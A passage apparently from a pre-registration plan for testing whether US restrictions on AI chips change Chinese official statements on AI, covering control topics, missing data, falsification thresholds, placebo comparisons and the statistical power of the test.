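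| Rival topics | The same calculation for Chinese statements on Taiwan and on trade other than chips. |
| Missing data | A window without a Chinese statement on AI stays blank, and the report gives the number of blanks. |

The researcher also has to state in the registration which result would count against the hypothesis. A reasonable rule is that the hypothesis fails if the 95 percent confidence interval for the rise, after subtracting the rival topics, lies entirely below half a standard deviation. It gains support if the rise is larger than 95 percent of the rises after placebo dates and the costly acts also increase. Any other result is inconclusive, and the researcher publishes it as inconclusive.

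If pressure has no effect, the test would need about 16 restrictions to have an even chance of ruling out a rise of that size. At two restrictions a year, that would take until around 2034. Including restrictions on telecoms and other technology would give an answer sooner, but it would test a broader claim than the one about AI. The reverse test, whether Washington makes better offers after Chinese restrictions, should be registered in the same document, since the method can be applied to pressure from either government.
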